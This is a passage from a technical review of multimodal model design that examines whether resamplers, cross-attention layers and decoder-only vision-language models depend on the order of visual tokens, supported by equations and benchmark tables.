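Qwen-VL is the best evidence here that a complete model with a resampler can locate objects. It scored 85.48% on RefCOCOg's test set, well above the retrained Q-Formers. Bai and colleagues trained it on about 21 million examples that link words to boxes, the kind of training that Pantazopoulos and colleagues recommend. But Qwen-VL also has eight times as many queries as BLIP-2, larger images, two-dimensional position codes and a language model that was trained too. Its score therefore doesn't show how much the codes helped and how much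 the data did.

### Tying queries to places

Newer work tries to give queries the coverage that pooling has. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MS-Resampler*, assign each query an anchor in the image and favour the patches around it. They use the vision encoder and training data of LLaVA-1.5 and reduce its 576 features to 144, so that each anchor is at the centre of a block of two by two patches. The attention becomes

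$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{c}} + \beta B\right)V,$$

where $c$ is the dimension of a key and the entries of $B$ start at 0 for patches inside a square window around the anchor and at −1 for all others. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference, which is soft. If $\beta$ were 1 and all patches had equal content scores, a query with a window of two by two patches would give them 1.9% of its weight instead of 0.7%. The full design runs three such resamplers with different window sizes and combines their outputs.

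The matrix $B$ belongs to places in the list. After a shuffle of the features, the attention weights on the original features come from

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{c}} + \beta BP\right),$$

so the output changes unless $\beta$ is zero or every row of $B$ is constant. Li and colleagues thus give up order invariance to get local coverage. Their outputs also have a meaningful order, because output $i$ always has the same anchor.

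The table gives the average over eight benchmarks as a percentage of LLaVA-1.5's scores with all 576 tokens. MQT-LLaVA is an earlier resampler whose queries have no anchors. Its average is calculated from its published scores on the same eight benchmarks.

| Connector with 144 outputs | Average, % | GQA | TextVQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQT-LLaVA | 97.1 | 61.4 | 52.6 |
| One window, 2 by 2 | 99.56 | 61.4 | 57.1 |
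| One window, 6 by 6 | 99.75 | 61.9 | 56.8 |
| One window, 12 by 12 | 100.01 | 61.8 | 56.9 |
| One window, 24 by 24 | 99.69 | 60.9 | 56.5 |
| Three windows: 2, 6 and 14 | 100.59 | 62.0 | 57.2 |

On general benchmarks, a resampler with anchored queries can apparently match a model that keeps all its patches. Window size makes little difference, since a single window of any size closes at least 2.5 points of the 3.5-point gap between MQT-LLaVA and the full design. Either anchoring the queries matters far more than narrowing the windows, or the gain comes from other differences between the two models, such as their training.

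Scores for a version with $\beta = 0$ would settle this, but Li and colleagues say only that it performed worse. The 24 by 24 window is not a substitute. It has the same dimensions as the whole grid, but when centred on an anchor in the corner, it covers only 13 by 13 patches, or 29% of the image.

None of the benchmarks is purely spatial. The biggest improvement over MQT-LLaVA is on TextVQA, whose questions are about text in photographs and depend on fine detail. On GQA, which includes questions about relations, the difference is 0.6 points. Anchored queries have therefore closed the gap in general accuracy, but the gap that Cha and colleagues found on spatial tasks may remain.

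An experiment could train the same 144 queries with and without the anchoring bias and test both versions on left–right questions about mirrored pairs of images. A third version could give each query an equally small set of patches scattered at random over the image. This version would depend on order as much as the anchored one, but its queries would not cover local regions. If only the anchored version outperformed the one without the bias, the benefit would come from local coverage, and sensitivity to order would be a side effect.

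## Models that read images through cross-attention

A resampler uses cross-attention once, before the language model receives any input. Flamingo and its successors also use cross-attention inside the language model, where text tokens attend to the visual tokens in dedicated layers and the visual tokens never join the text sequence. For a single image, this design usually makes the order of the visual tokens irrelevant.

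### The layer and its gate

Alayrac and colleagues took a language model trained only on text, froze its weights and inserted new layers between the existing ones. Let the rows of $Y$ be the current vectors of the text tokens and the rows of $X$ the visual tokens. Leaving out normalisation, a new layer computes

$$Y' = Y + \tanh(\alpha_1)\,\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{(YW_Q)(XW_K)^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + M\right) X W_V ,$$

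$$Y'' = Y' + \tanh(\alpha_2)\,\operatorname{FFN}(Y') .$$

The text supplies the queries, and the image supplies only keys and values. The mask $M$ determines which images a word can attend to, and FFN is a feed-forward network. The gates $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$ are each a single number, learned separately in each layer. Both start at 0, and $\tanh 0 = 0$, so before training the model produces the same output as the original language model. In the 3-billion-parameter Flamingo, the gates quickly moved away from zero at all depths, which suggests that every part of the language model uses the image.

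In the frozen layers between the cross-attention layers, text tokens attend to one another under the usual causal mask. These frozen layers do not change $X$, so every cross-attention layer computes its keys and values from the same visual tokens, using its own $W_K$ and $W_V$.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a larger version, with a cross-attention layer after every fourth self-attention layer. Image tokens skip the language model's own layers, which saves a lot of computation because an image in Meta's training data averaged 2,308 tokens and its text only 192. But the cross-attention layers add about 100 billion parameters to the 405-billion-parameter model.

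### Why the order cancels at every depth

Suppose that the visual keys have no position code tied to their place in the list, and that the mask treats all tokens of an image alike. If $PX$ replaces $X$, the permutation cancels in the first cross-attention layer, so the text vectors do not change. The self-attention layers that follow involve only text, so the next cross-attention layer receives the same text vectors and the same set of visual tokens. By induction, the text vectors stay the same through the last layer, and so does the answer, apart from rounding.

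In a decoder-only model, by contrast, the causal mask lets the order change the visual tokens themselves from the first layer on.

Published code is consistent with the assumptions. vLLM's version of Llama 3.2 Vision normalises the visual keys but doesn't apply rotary position embeddings to them, and it turns off the causal mask in cross-attention. The Kempner Institute's *Source code for kempnerforge.model.cross_attention* also has no causal mask on the image axis.

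This result follows mathematically, so it doesn't need an accuracy test. If shuffling one image's tokens changed Llama 3.2 Vision's answers by more than rounding can explain, the code would have a bug.

### What breaks the symmetry

Real systems often add something that belongs to a place in the list. With a mask, a shuffle turns the attention weights on the original tokens into

$$\operatorname{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}} + MP\right),$$

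so the output is certain to stay the same only if $MP = M$, which means that tokens may trade places only with tokens that have the same mask. Flamingo lets each word attend only to the most recent image before it. Its visual tokens can therefore change places within an image, but exchanging two images can change the answer. PyTorch's documentation also describes building a separate mask for each image.

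Rotary codes on the keys have a similar effect. If the key at place $n$ has position id $p_n$, word $i$'s score for that key is $q_i^\top R_{p_n-p_i}k_n$, and a full shuffle changes the score whenever $p_n$ differs between the places. *mPLUG-Owl3* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives all patches of an image the position of that image's placeholder in the text. These ids show where each image belongs in a document but leave the patches within it interchangeable. *CoMemo* gives each visual key its token's position id in the input sequence, which distinguishes the patches.

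| System | What depends on place in the list | Reordering that cannot change the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Flamingo | mask for each image | within an image |
| Llama 3.2 Vision | mask for each image | within an image, even between tiles |
| mPLUG-Owl3 | mask and one rotary position for each image | within an image |
| NVLM-X | mask that ties a text tag to each tile | within a tile |
| NVLM-H | thumbnail tokens in the text sequence | among the tile tokens |
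| CoMemo | rotary position of each key; image tokens also in the text sequence | none |

Dai, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *NVLM*, built a decoder-only model (NVLM-D), a cross-attention model (NVLM-X) and a hybrid (NVLM-H). The entries for NVLM-X and NVLM-H assume that the visual keys have no position codes. Dai and colleagues list two main differences between NVLM-X and Flamingo, neither of which concerns position codes. They dropped the resampler, which had hurt the reading of dense text, and they trained the language model too.

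### Tiles that the model cannot tell apart

Exact invariance can lose information when an encoder processes the tiles of a large image separately. NVLM cuts an image into up to six tiles, encodes each one on its own and adds a thumbnail of the whole image. Cross-attention then receives all the tokens as one unordered set. Swapping the left and right halves of a two-tile image would leave the set of tile tokens unchanged and alter only the thumbnail.

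Dai and colleagues solve this in NVLM-X by adding a tag for each tile, such as "tile 1", to the text sequence. Each tag can attend only to the tokens of its own tile. In a 34-billion-parameter version, the tags raised accuracy on ChartQA from 73.2% to 79.2% and on DocVQA from 75.4% to 80.9%. On MMMU, a set of college-level questions, the gain was only 1.1 points.

The tags helped the decoder-only NVLM-D about as much, raising ChartQA from 76.1% to 81.1% and DocVQA from 80.2% to 87.4%. This is surprising because the token order in NVLM-D already shows which tile comes first. If the model had used that order well, the tags should have added less than in NVLM-X. The two models had different training schedules, so the gains are only roughly comparable, but the result fits the small effect of tile order in InternVL3 when a thumbnail was present.

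NVLM-H puts the thumbnail's tokens in the text sequence and reads the tiles through cross-attention, where its tile tags are extra keys among the visual tokens. Without position codes, attention treats the tags and visual tokens as one unordered set, so a tag cannot mark the tokens next to it. The tags could at most show how many tiles there are. Dai and colleagues report that the tags still improved text reading, so either the number of tiles is useful or something else in the implementation links each tag to its tile.

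Llama 3.2 Vision avoids the problem in its image encoder. In vLLM's code, the encoder adds codes for both the patch and the tile, then lets the patches of all tiles attend to one another. Each visual token can therefore carry information about which tile it came from, and the language model can read the tokens in any order without losing that information.

### Comparisons with matched training data

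Meta released Llama 3.2 Vision in September 2024 (Hugging Face, *Mllama*). Its successor, Llama 4, released in April 2025, uses early fusion, in which text and image tokens share one sequence (Hugging Face, *Llama4*). Böhle, Royer and colleagues at the research laboratory Kyutai returned to cross-attention in *CASA* (2025), mainly because it suits live video. In their streaming test, a cross-attention model processed 6.8 frames per second, compared with 1.2 for a model that inserts image tokens into the text.

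Three groups have trained both designs on the same data. Each column below is labeled with the language model a group used, and each cell gives the score with image tokens in the text sequence, then the score with cross-attention. The InternLM results come from *CoMemo*, the Qwen2 results from Dai and colleagues, and the Helium1 results from Böhle and colleagues.

| Benchmark | InternLM-1.8B | Qwen2-72B | Helium1-2B |
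|---|---|---|---|
| ChartQA (charts) | 75.6 → 69.4 | 86.0 → 82.9 | 80.0 → 75.9 |
| DocVQA (documents) | – | 92.6 → 82.9 | 87.2 → 85.8 |
| InfographicVQA (infographics) | – | – | 55.3 → 51.8 |
| TextVQA (text in photographs) | 74.2 → 68.8 | 82.1 → 80.2 | 74.4 → 73.8 |
| AI2D (diagrams) | 74.3 → 69.9 | 85.2 → 84.2 | 64.6 → 66.2 |
| RealWorldQA (everyday scenes) | – | 69.7 → 66.1 | 59.6 → 58.0 |
| GQA (objects and relations) | – | – | 54.0 → 54.3 |

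In all three comparisons, the cross-attention model scores three to six points lower on charts. The InternLM pair probably overstates the difference because its cross-attention model uses fewer image tokens, as *CoMemo* notes. On GQA, the Helium1 models score almost the same.

The results differ most on DocVQA, where the loss was 9.7 points in NVLM and 1.4 with Helium1. Dai and colleagues kept the vision encoder frozen, while Böhle and colleagues trained its last four layers. A frozen encoder probably hurts cross-attention more, since a decoder-only model can keep processing the visual tokens in its own layers. NVLM-X also has only one cross-attention layer for every eight self-attention layers, but that may matter less. When Böhle and colleagues replaced every fourth self-attention layer with cross-attention instead of every second, their average score on documents and charts fell only from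 68.4 to 67.8.

Cross-attention does not by itself rule out high document scores. Dai and colleagues list 92.2% on DocVQA for Meta's 70-billion-parameter cross-attention model, nearly the same as NVLM-D's 92.6%. The comparison is not matched, because Meta trained its encoder together with the new layers on about six billion image–text pairs. Still, Meta's score suggests that the large loss in NVLM-X resulted from how that model was trained.

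### Is the missing order to blame?

Cross-attention and decoder-only models differ in more than their sensitivity to order. Böhle and colleagues list five differences, one of which is that cross-attention models normally don't update the image tokens from layer to layer. In a smaller experiment with a frozen encoder, they passed the image tokens through the language model's feed-forward networks, and the average score for documents and charts rose from 55.7 to 58.1. Feed-forward networks are equivariant, so this change gives the model no new information about order. Some of the loss on charts therefore seems to come from not updating the image tokens.

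Another variant lets words attend to the image and to nearby text in a single operation. Böhle and colleagues describe it as self-attention within a local window, which would also give the image tokens position ids. With Helium1, it scored 75.3 on ChartQA, 85.1 on DocVQA and 52.1 on InfographicVQA, all within a point of plain cross-attention. Position ids on the keys evidently made little difference to performance on these tasks.

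The ablation in *CoMemo* supports the same conclusion. *CoMemo* tests its two-dimensional position scheme in models with and without its cross-attention path, which runs beside the ordinary text sequence. The scheme raised the overall score by 1.5 points with cross-attention and by 1.3 without it. Scores on text, charts and diagrams fell by 2.2 points with cross-attention and by 1.8 without it. Most of the scheme's effect thus appears even when there are no cross-attention keys to assign positions to, though these are single training runs.

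NVLM-H's language model processes the thumbnail in the text sequence, with position ids and a causal mask, yet NVLM-H scores only 0.2 points higher than NVLM-X on DocVQA and 0.4 higher on ChartQA. This suggests that an ordered overview of the page helps little on these benchmarks. However, small print is hard to read in a thumbnail, and the tile tokens that contain it remain unordered, so their order could still matter.

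Comparing cross-attention with Q-Former helps separate the effects of order and compression, because neither depends on the order of the image features but only Q-Former compresses them. Böhle and colleagues also trained Helium1 with a Q-Former, and its average score for documents and charts was 62.7 with 128 queries and 56.0 with 32, compared with 71.2 for plain cross-attention and 74.2 for inserting all the tokens. A model that doesn't depend on order can come within three points of one that does if it keeps the individual patches. Compressing them into 128 vectors lowers the average by 11.5 points relative to inserting all the tokens.

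Converting a finished model is harder. Böhle and colleagues added cross-attention layers to Qwen2.5-VL-3B and trained only these and the encoder's last four blocks. Compared with their own run of the original model, scores fell by 2.0 points on GQA and 2.8 on ChartQA, but on InfographicVQA they fell from 75.1 to 57.4. The version with joint attention to text scored no better on InfographicVQA, at 56.8. The original language model had learned to process image tokens in its own layers, and a short period of training may not be enough to replace that.

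### Layout from the encoder alone

A cross-attention model that is exactly invariant to visual token order can get information about the layout within an image only from the contents of the visual tokens. Some decoder-only models can also rely partly on token order for this information.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that encoders trained to match images with text do not preserve fine-grained location information. Meta therefore gave the language model features from five intermediate encoder layers as well as the last one, for a total of 7,680 numbers per patch. It also added eight self-attention layers to the encoder.

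How well cross-attention works for layout has yet to be measured. The matched comparisons cover charts and documents well, but none of their benchmarks separately tests whether a model can tell left from right or above from below. Comparing finished models is less informative. *Diagnosing Bottlenecks in Data Visualization Understanding by Vision-Language Models* (2025) tests Llama 3.2 Vision alongside LLaVA-OneVision and InternVL3, but each has a different vision encoder and language model, so a difference in their scores could have many causes.

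The mirror test that Cui, Yang and colleagues ran on Qwen and InternVL models would suit Llama 3.2 Vision well, although an experimenter would have to mirror the encoder's tile codes as well as its patch codes. If the answers didn't match those for a flipped image, token order couldn't be the reason. The model would either be relying on cues in the pixels, such as the direction a person is facing, or guessing.

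## Which designs should depend on token order

A cross-attention model gives the same answer regardless of the order in which its software lists the image tokens, while a LLaVA model may not. This counts in favour of cross-attention, because a model's answers should depend on where things are in the image and not on how the tokens are listed.

Both demands become precise if we write an image as a set of pairs,

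$$\{(x_1,p_1),\,(x_2,p_2),\,\dots,\,(x_N,p_N)\},$$

where $x_i$ is the content of a patch and $p_i$ its row and column. Exchanging $p_1$ and $p_2$ makes a different picture, perhaps one with the cup on the other side of the plate, and the right answer may change. Exchanging the first pair with the second changes nothing, because a set has no order.

Nobody shuffles visual tokens in ordinary use, so order sensitivity affects users only indirectly, as a bias towards objects in one part of the image.

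### The case for ignoring the order

The argument for invariance assumes, first, that the scan order is a convention and, second, that the model gets the tokens' coordinates by another route. If both premises are true, the order contains nothing the model needs. *Rethinking Visual Information Processing in Multimodal LLMs* (2025) relies on the first premise when it objects that causal attention updates visual tokens very unevenly even though they have no order in time. This premise is hard to dispute for photographs, since scanning column by column would work as well as row by row. Whether the second premise is true depends on the model, and for some models it is false.

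Consider a model that feeds raw patches to the language model without any position code and numbers them in one sequence from $s$. The ids are then the only record of the layout. In a grid $W$ patches wide, the patch with id $p$ is at

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{p-s}{W} \right\rfloor, \qquad c = (p-s) \bmod W .$$

A full shuffle destroys this record, but changing only the token order while each token keeps its id preserves it. The model therefore depends on the ids, and token order matters only because the ids are assigned in that order. The model also needs $W$, the number of patches per row, because twelve patches have the same ids whether they form three rows of four or two rows of six. A marker at the end of each row resolves the ambiguity, and Shapourian and colleagues list LLaVA-OneVision and Molmo among the models that use one.

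Recent designs mostly avoid depending on token order. Google's Gemma 4 vision encoders use both a two-dimensional RoPE and two-dimensional position embeddings, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). *NeoMME* (Lac and Wu, 2026) describes a document search model that has no vision encoder but still gives each patch a row id and a column id.

Separately encoded tiles violate the second premise in a different way, because their position codes repeat from tile to tile. Without a thumbnail, InternVL3 lost some accuracy when its tiles changed places. A code or text tag for each tile could indicate its place in the image as well as the order does.

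When a model is given several images, whether their order should affect its answer depends on the question. "What is in the first image?" refers to the order, so a model that ignored order could not answer it. "Are these two books of the same kind?" should get the same answer in either order. Cheng, Zhang and Qiu (2026), in *Reducing Permutation Sensitivity in Multimodal Large Language Models*, tested questions of the second type on 153 pairs of book covers and 1,000 pairs of photographs from POPE. They then gave both images the same starting id and blocked attention between them, without any training. The table shows the results before and after these changes.

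| Model | Books: same answer in both orders, % | Books: accuracy, % | POPE: same answer in both orders, % | POPE: accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 92.2 → 99.4 | 74.8 → 77.8 | 73.5 → 98.8 | 77.8 → 77.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 90.9 → 98.0 | 61.4 → 84.0 | 81.5 → 98.2 | 66.3 → 74.9 |
| InternVL3.5-4B | 90.9 → 96.1 | 52.9 → 80.4 | 87.9 → 99.5 | 76.6 → 75.9 |

Before the change, LLaVA-1.5 gave different answers to more than a quarter of the POPE pairs when the photographs were swapped. This is clearly an artefact, and removing it barely reduced accuracy. The large gains on book covers are harder to interpret, because on yes-or-no questions a model can gain that much just by giving the more frequent answer more often.

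Blocking attention between the images did little harm, which is somewhat surprising. *Seen but Unsaid* (2026) points out that under a causal mask, a model can compare two images only by having the second image's tokens attend to the first's, or through later tokens. The block leaves only the later tokens, which were apparently enough for these questions. Matching small details across images may need direct attention between them.

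Cheng and colleagues also found that a partial fix can make a model more sensitive to order. They put the answer options of multiple-choice questions in all 24 possible orders, and LLaVA-1.5 gave the same answer every time on 49.3% of questions. Tying only the position ids to the options' contents lowered this to 20.0%, and tying only the mask lowered it to 26.7%. Tying both raised it to 96.0%. These options were text, but the result probably carries over to images, because a trained model depends on position ids and a mask that agree.

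The order of video frames matters because the same frames can show a door opening or closing, depending on which comes first. But a time id or a written timestamp can record when each frame was taken, so token order need not carry that information. The patches within a frame have no order in time.

### The case for a meaningful order

Defenders of order start from the language model. Truong, Tran and colleagues (2025), in *Directed-Tokens*, argue that an autoregressive model conditions each element on the ones before it, so a wrong order deprives it of the right context. For text this is correct. But what a multimodal model learns to estimate is

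$$P(y_1,\dots,y_n \mid v_1,\dots,v_k,\ \text{question}),$$

the probability of the answer $y$ given the visual tokens $v$. The model predicts the answer one token at a time, but it never predicts the visual tokens, and nothing in this quantity requires them to have an order. The argument is better as a claim about habit. The weights come from a model trained on ordered text, and they may work best on input that resembles it.

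Truong and colleagues' own method does not test that claim. They train a variant of LLaVA-1.5 on jigsaw puzzles, giving it a caption and an image with shuffled patches and having it predict the permutation. It makes the prediction from a special token at the end of the input, because a causal model can attend to both image and caption only from there. They shuffle the patches before the vision encoder, so the model receives a scrambled picture, and solving the puzzle requires knowledge of where things belong. This trains the model to depend on layout, which both sides want. Such training is needed, since LLaVA-1.5's score on illustrated school science questions fell only from 66.8 to 64.1 when Truong and colleagues replaced every image with a black one.

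*Pts3D-LLM* (2025) compares token orders more directly. Its model answers questions about scanned rooms using either all 6,272 visual tokens from 32 camera views or a sample of 4,096 of them. Each token already encodes its position in the room. The table gives scores averaged over five random seeds, relative to an earlier model set at 100. "Random" means a new shuffle at every pass through the model.

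| Tokens and their order | Overall | Finding objects | Describing objects | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All tokens, patch order | 101.1 | 102.8 | 98.8 | 100.3 |
| All tokens, random | 97.0 | 99.4 | 93.5 | 96.2 |
| Sample, object tokens last | 100.5 | 101.4 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Sample, patch order | 98.9 | 99.4 | 96.6 | 99.7 |
| Sample, random | 94.3 | 97.5 | 84.9 | 96.2 |

Patch order beats random order by about four points in one case and four and a half in the other. This appears to refute the argument for invariance, since order still matters even though every token has its coordinates, but there are two other possible explanations. The paper notes that the language model was trained extensively on ordinary video and so has an affinity for sequences in that order, which a short period of further training may not remove. The coordinates are also incomplete, because the position code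 gives a token's place in the room but not the camera view it came from, whereas patch order keeps tokens from the same view together. Adding a code for the view and repeating the shuffle could separate the two explanations.

Putting object tokens last raised the score for describing objects by 3.4 points over patch order, but the score for answering questions by only 0.1. The gain fits the defenders' case, since a causal mask gives the last tokens the most context and they are also closest to the question. But the new order also gives the model information about which tokens belong together. A separate detector finds the objects, and the tokens inside each object's box are listed as a group, from the smallest object to the largest. Placing the same groups first would show how much of the gain comes from being last.

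An earlier method, concentric causal attention (2024), uses a token order designed for photographs. It numbers the patches in rings from the edge of the image to the centre, so a 24 by 24 grid needs 12 position ids instead of 576, and the central patches get the ids closest to the question's. This order suits photographs with the main subject in the middle but is a poor match for charts with labels along the edges.

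### Pages and their reading order

Documents are the best case for a meaningful token order, but they don't justify using raster order. If a page is 24 patches wide and has two columns of text, raster order lists twelve patches from the left column, then twelve from the right, and so on down the page. Each line is then followed by part of the other column instead of the next line in its own column.

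Wei, Sun and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek-OCR 2*, therefore let the model choose the order. A first stage turns a page of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels into 256 visual tokens. These enter a second stage, a small language model serving as an encoder, together with 256 learned queries. With 1 for "may attend" and 0 for "may not", the mask is

$$\begin{pmatrix} \mathbf{1} & \mathbf{0} \\ \mathbf{1} & L \end{pmatrix},$$

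where the upper row of blocks belongs to the visual tokens, the lower row to the queries, and $L$ has ones on and below the diagonal. Visual tokens attend to one another in both directions. Each query attends to all visual tokens and to the queries before it, and only the queries' outputs go on to the language model that writes the text. Q-Former's queries have no such sequence. Here the fifth query can build on what the first four have gathered, so the list of outputs can follow the course of the text.

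The mask treats all visual tokens alike. If the encoder keeps the one-dimensional RoPE of Qwen2-0.5B, the language model it was trained from, the visual tokens still have raster position ids when they enter the encoder. In that case, an order-only edit at that point would change nothing, but a full shuffle could.

On OmniDocBench, a test with 1,355 document pages, the overall score rose from 87.36 for the first DeepSeek-OCR to 91.09 for its successor. The error in reading order, measured as an edit distance, fell from 0.085 to 0.057. Wei and colleagues credit the new encoder, but besides changing the token order, it has 500 million parameters instead of 300 million and starts from a language model instead of CLIP. The training data also changed slightly. They don't report a version in which the queries attend to one another in both directions, a comparison that would isolate the effect of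 the causal order.

The results by document type are mixed evidence that reordering was the main cause of the improvement, since complicated layouts would then be expected to improve most. The reading-order error fell from 0.089 to 0.035 for handwritten and other notes, but only from 0.101 to 0.100 for magazines. For newspapers it fell from 0.217 to 0.176, which was still the highest error of any category.

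The rival model dots.ocr has no learned reordering, yet its reading-order error of 0.053 is slightly better than that of DeepSeek-OCR 2, according to Wei and colleagues, who developed the latter. They describe raster order as the universal practice among conventional models such as dots.ocr. However, dots.ocr uses more than 6,000 visual tokens per page, against at most 1,120 for DeepSeek-OCR 2. A language model can evidently write text in reading order from visual tokens in raster order, by attending to the right place at each step. Reordering may still let it do this with fewer visual tokens.

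### Attention in both directions

Designers can remove the causal mask among image tokens instead of looking for a better order. Google's 2024 model *PaliGemma* and several later models do this in different ways.

| Model | Attention among image tokens | Position ids | Can an order-only edit change the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | causal | one-dimensional | yes |
| Qwen3-VL | causal | time, height, width | yes |
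| PaliGemma | two-way, together with the prompt | one-dimensional | no |
| Gemma 3 | two-way within an image | one-dimensional | only where a sliding window cuts through the image |
| ZAYA1-VL | two-way within and across images | one-dimensional | yes, through convolutions |
| Diffusion models such as LLaDA-V | two-way everywhere | one-dimensional | no |
| NeoMME | two-way, mostly in sliding windows | row and column | yes, through the windows |

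Every model in the table with one-dimensional ids remains sensitive to a full shuffle, because the shuffled patches get new ids. Shapourian and colleagues note that Molmo and its 2026-era successor Molmo2 also number their patches in raster order with ordinary RoPE. So more models have changed the mask than have changed the numbering.

Two entries can depend on token order even with a two-way mask and ids that stay with their tokens. ZAYA1-VL's attention layers contain short convolutions that mix each token with its neighbours in the sequence. NeoMME limits most layers to a window of 256 or 1,024 tokens on either side. A page of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels has 64 patches per row plus a row marker. With the 256-token window, a patch can therefore attend to its whole row but, within its own column, only to patches up to three rows away ($3 \times 65 = 195$, while $4 \times 65 = 260$). If the software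 listed the page column by column, the window would be tall and narrow instead.

Diffusion models fill in all the words of an answer over several rounds, and every token can attend to every other. Hong, Yoon and Hwang (2026) found in *Mitigating Mask Prior Drift and Positional Attention Collapse* that attention to visual tokens still weakened with distance, so two-way attention doesn't remove RoPE's preference for nearby tokens. In raster order, the patches nearest the answer are those at the bottom of the picture. They also found that the words being generated gave about as much total attention to placeholders, which have no content yet, as to the image.

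*Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that image tokens in Gemma 3 cannot attend to a question that follows them, whereas in T5Gemma 2, a version with a separate encoder, image and prompt attend to each other. Shapourian and colleagues decided against this two-way attention for ZAYA1-VL because their training examples often have several questions about one image, and information would leak between questions through the image tokens.

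### How much the causal mask costs

*PaliGemma* (2024) reports that its two-way attention mask did clearly better than a causal mask on the prompt alone or on both the prompt and the image. Both causal masks prevent the image tokens from attending to the prompt, so the result does not show how much two-way attention among the image tokens contributes.

Wu, Kim and Akata (2026), in *From Drop-off to Recovery*, isolated that contribution. They trained LLaVA-1.5 with a causal mask and again with two-way attention among image tokens only, using three vision encoders and otherwise the same settings. Then they trained simple classifiers to identify what each patch showed, such as wall or sky, from its token inside the language model. With CLIP as the encoder, two-way attention raised accuracy for the first patch by 14.35 points, a relative increase of 23.2%, which implies a rise from about 62%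 to 76%. The gap shrank quickly for later patches, so a token apparently needs only a modest number of visual tokens before it.

The causal mask therefore does lower performance, but mostly in specific cases. The best segmentation score (the average overlap between predicted and true regions) rose by only 0.42 points with CLIP and 0.32 with DINOv2, an encoder trained without text. It rose much more with SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, from 35.39 to 41.26.

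On ordinary questions the results point in several directions.

| Encoder | GQA | MMBench | POPE | TextVQA | VizWiz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, causal → two-way | 62.6 → 62.7 | 66.4 → 65.5 | 86.8 → 86.9 | 46.9 → 47.0 | 56.0 → 57.5 |
| SigLIP, causal → two-way | 61.1 → 62.1 | 63.7 → 66.9 | 84.4 → 84.8 | 50.2 → 53.6 | 58.2 → 53.3 |
| DINOv2, causal → two-way | 62.1 → 60.5 | 57.7 → 55.3 | 87.2 → 85.1 | 14.0 → 13.7 | 51.4 → 45.8 |

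On VizWiz, a set of questions from blind people about their own photographs, two-way attention raised the score by 1.5 points with CLIP but lowered it by 4.9 with SigLIP and 5.6 with DINOv2. Given changes this large, the smaller differences may be noise.

In two comparisons on newer models, two-way attention had a modest effect. In ZAYA1-VL, it gained one to three points on AI2D, ChartQA and InfographicVQA and lost slightly on perception and reasoning. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026) varied both the attention mask and the image's position in the prompt. With the image at the start, the two-way model scored 51.8, 32.8 and 48.8 on three tests, and the causal model scored 54.0, 32.5 and 48.3. With the image inside the user's message, the causal model improved sharply at training step 647, the earliest of the four versions, and its two-way counterpart followed at step 765.

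Changing a model's attention mask after training gives contradictory results. *Rethinking Causal Mask Attention for Vision-Language Inference* (2025) studied 15 tasks and found that letting visual tokens attend to later ones helped with questions about time, relations and text. *Aligning What Vision-Language Models See and Perceive with Adaptive Information Flow* (2026) found that the same kind of mask lowered performance, probably because it changes the distribution of attention too much. *Rethinking Visual Token Reduction in LVLMs Under Cross-Modal Misalignment* (2025) reported equal or slightly better results without the causal mask, but removed it only to decide which visual tokens to keep. Models trained with the mask being tested provide better evidence, and the mask makes little difference to them on average.

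### What each design needs

A decoder-only model with one-dimensional position ids needs token order when the order is the only record of the layout, as with raw patches that have no position code or tiles that have no tags. For a photograph in a single view, the encoder can supply the layout, and the remaining dependence on order is mostly harmless. The bias towards patches near the question is an artefact. On charts, the stronger LLaVA models lost a third or more of their scores after shuffling, which shows that they had learned to use the order, but not that reading a chart requires it. Meta's cross-attention model reads documents well even though it cannot tell patches apart by their place in the list.

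M-RoPE models need their row and column ids to draw exact boxes, but not the causal mask among patches, which mainly hurts the first few patches. The best reason to keep the mask is practical, since the language model was trained with it and it lets software store the results for earlier images and reuse them when a new one arrives. Two-way attention across images, as in ZAYA1-VL, would require recomputing the earlier images. Gemma 3's rule avoids this because each image attends only to itself and to what came before it.

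Resamplers should not depend on the order of the image features, as long as the features contain their own locations. Connectors with a local structure do depend on the order and have done better on spatial tasks, but local structure only requires identifying which patches are neighbours, which can be done without using their positions in the list. MS-Resampler, for example, favours patches near each query's anchor. If the software computed that preference from each patch's own row and column, it would move with the patch, and the connector would be both local and invariant to input order. Depending on the order of a resampler's outputs does no harm, because that order never changes in use.

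Cross-attention needs an order only between images, and between tiles if the encoder doesn't mark them. Ignoring token order otherwise leaves the model without a backup when the encoder gets the layout wrong, but token order was little help as a backup for photographs in decoder-only models. A designer who still wants a backup can add row and column codes to the visual keys, which would give the model coordinates without making it depend on token order.
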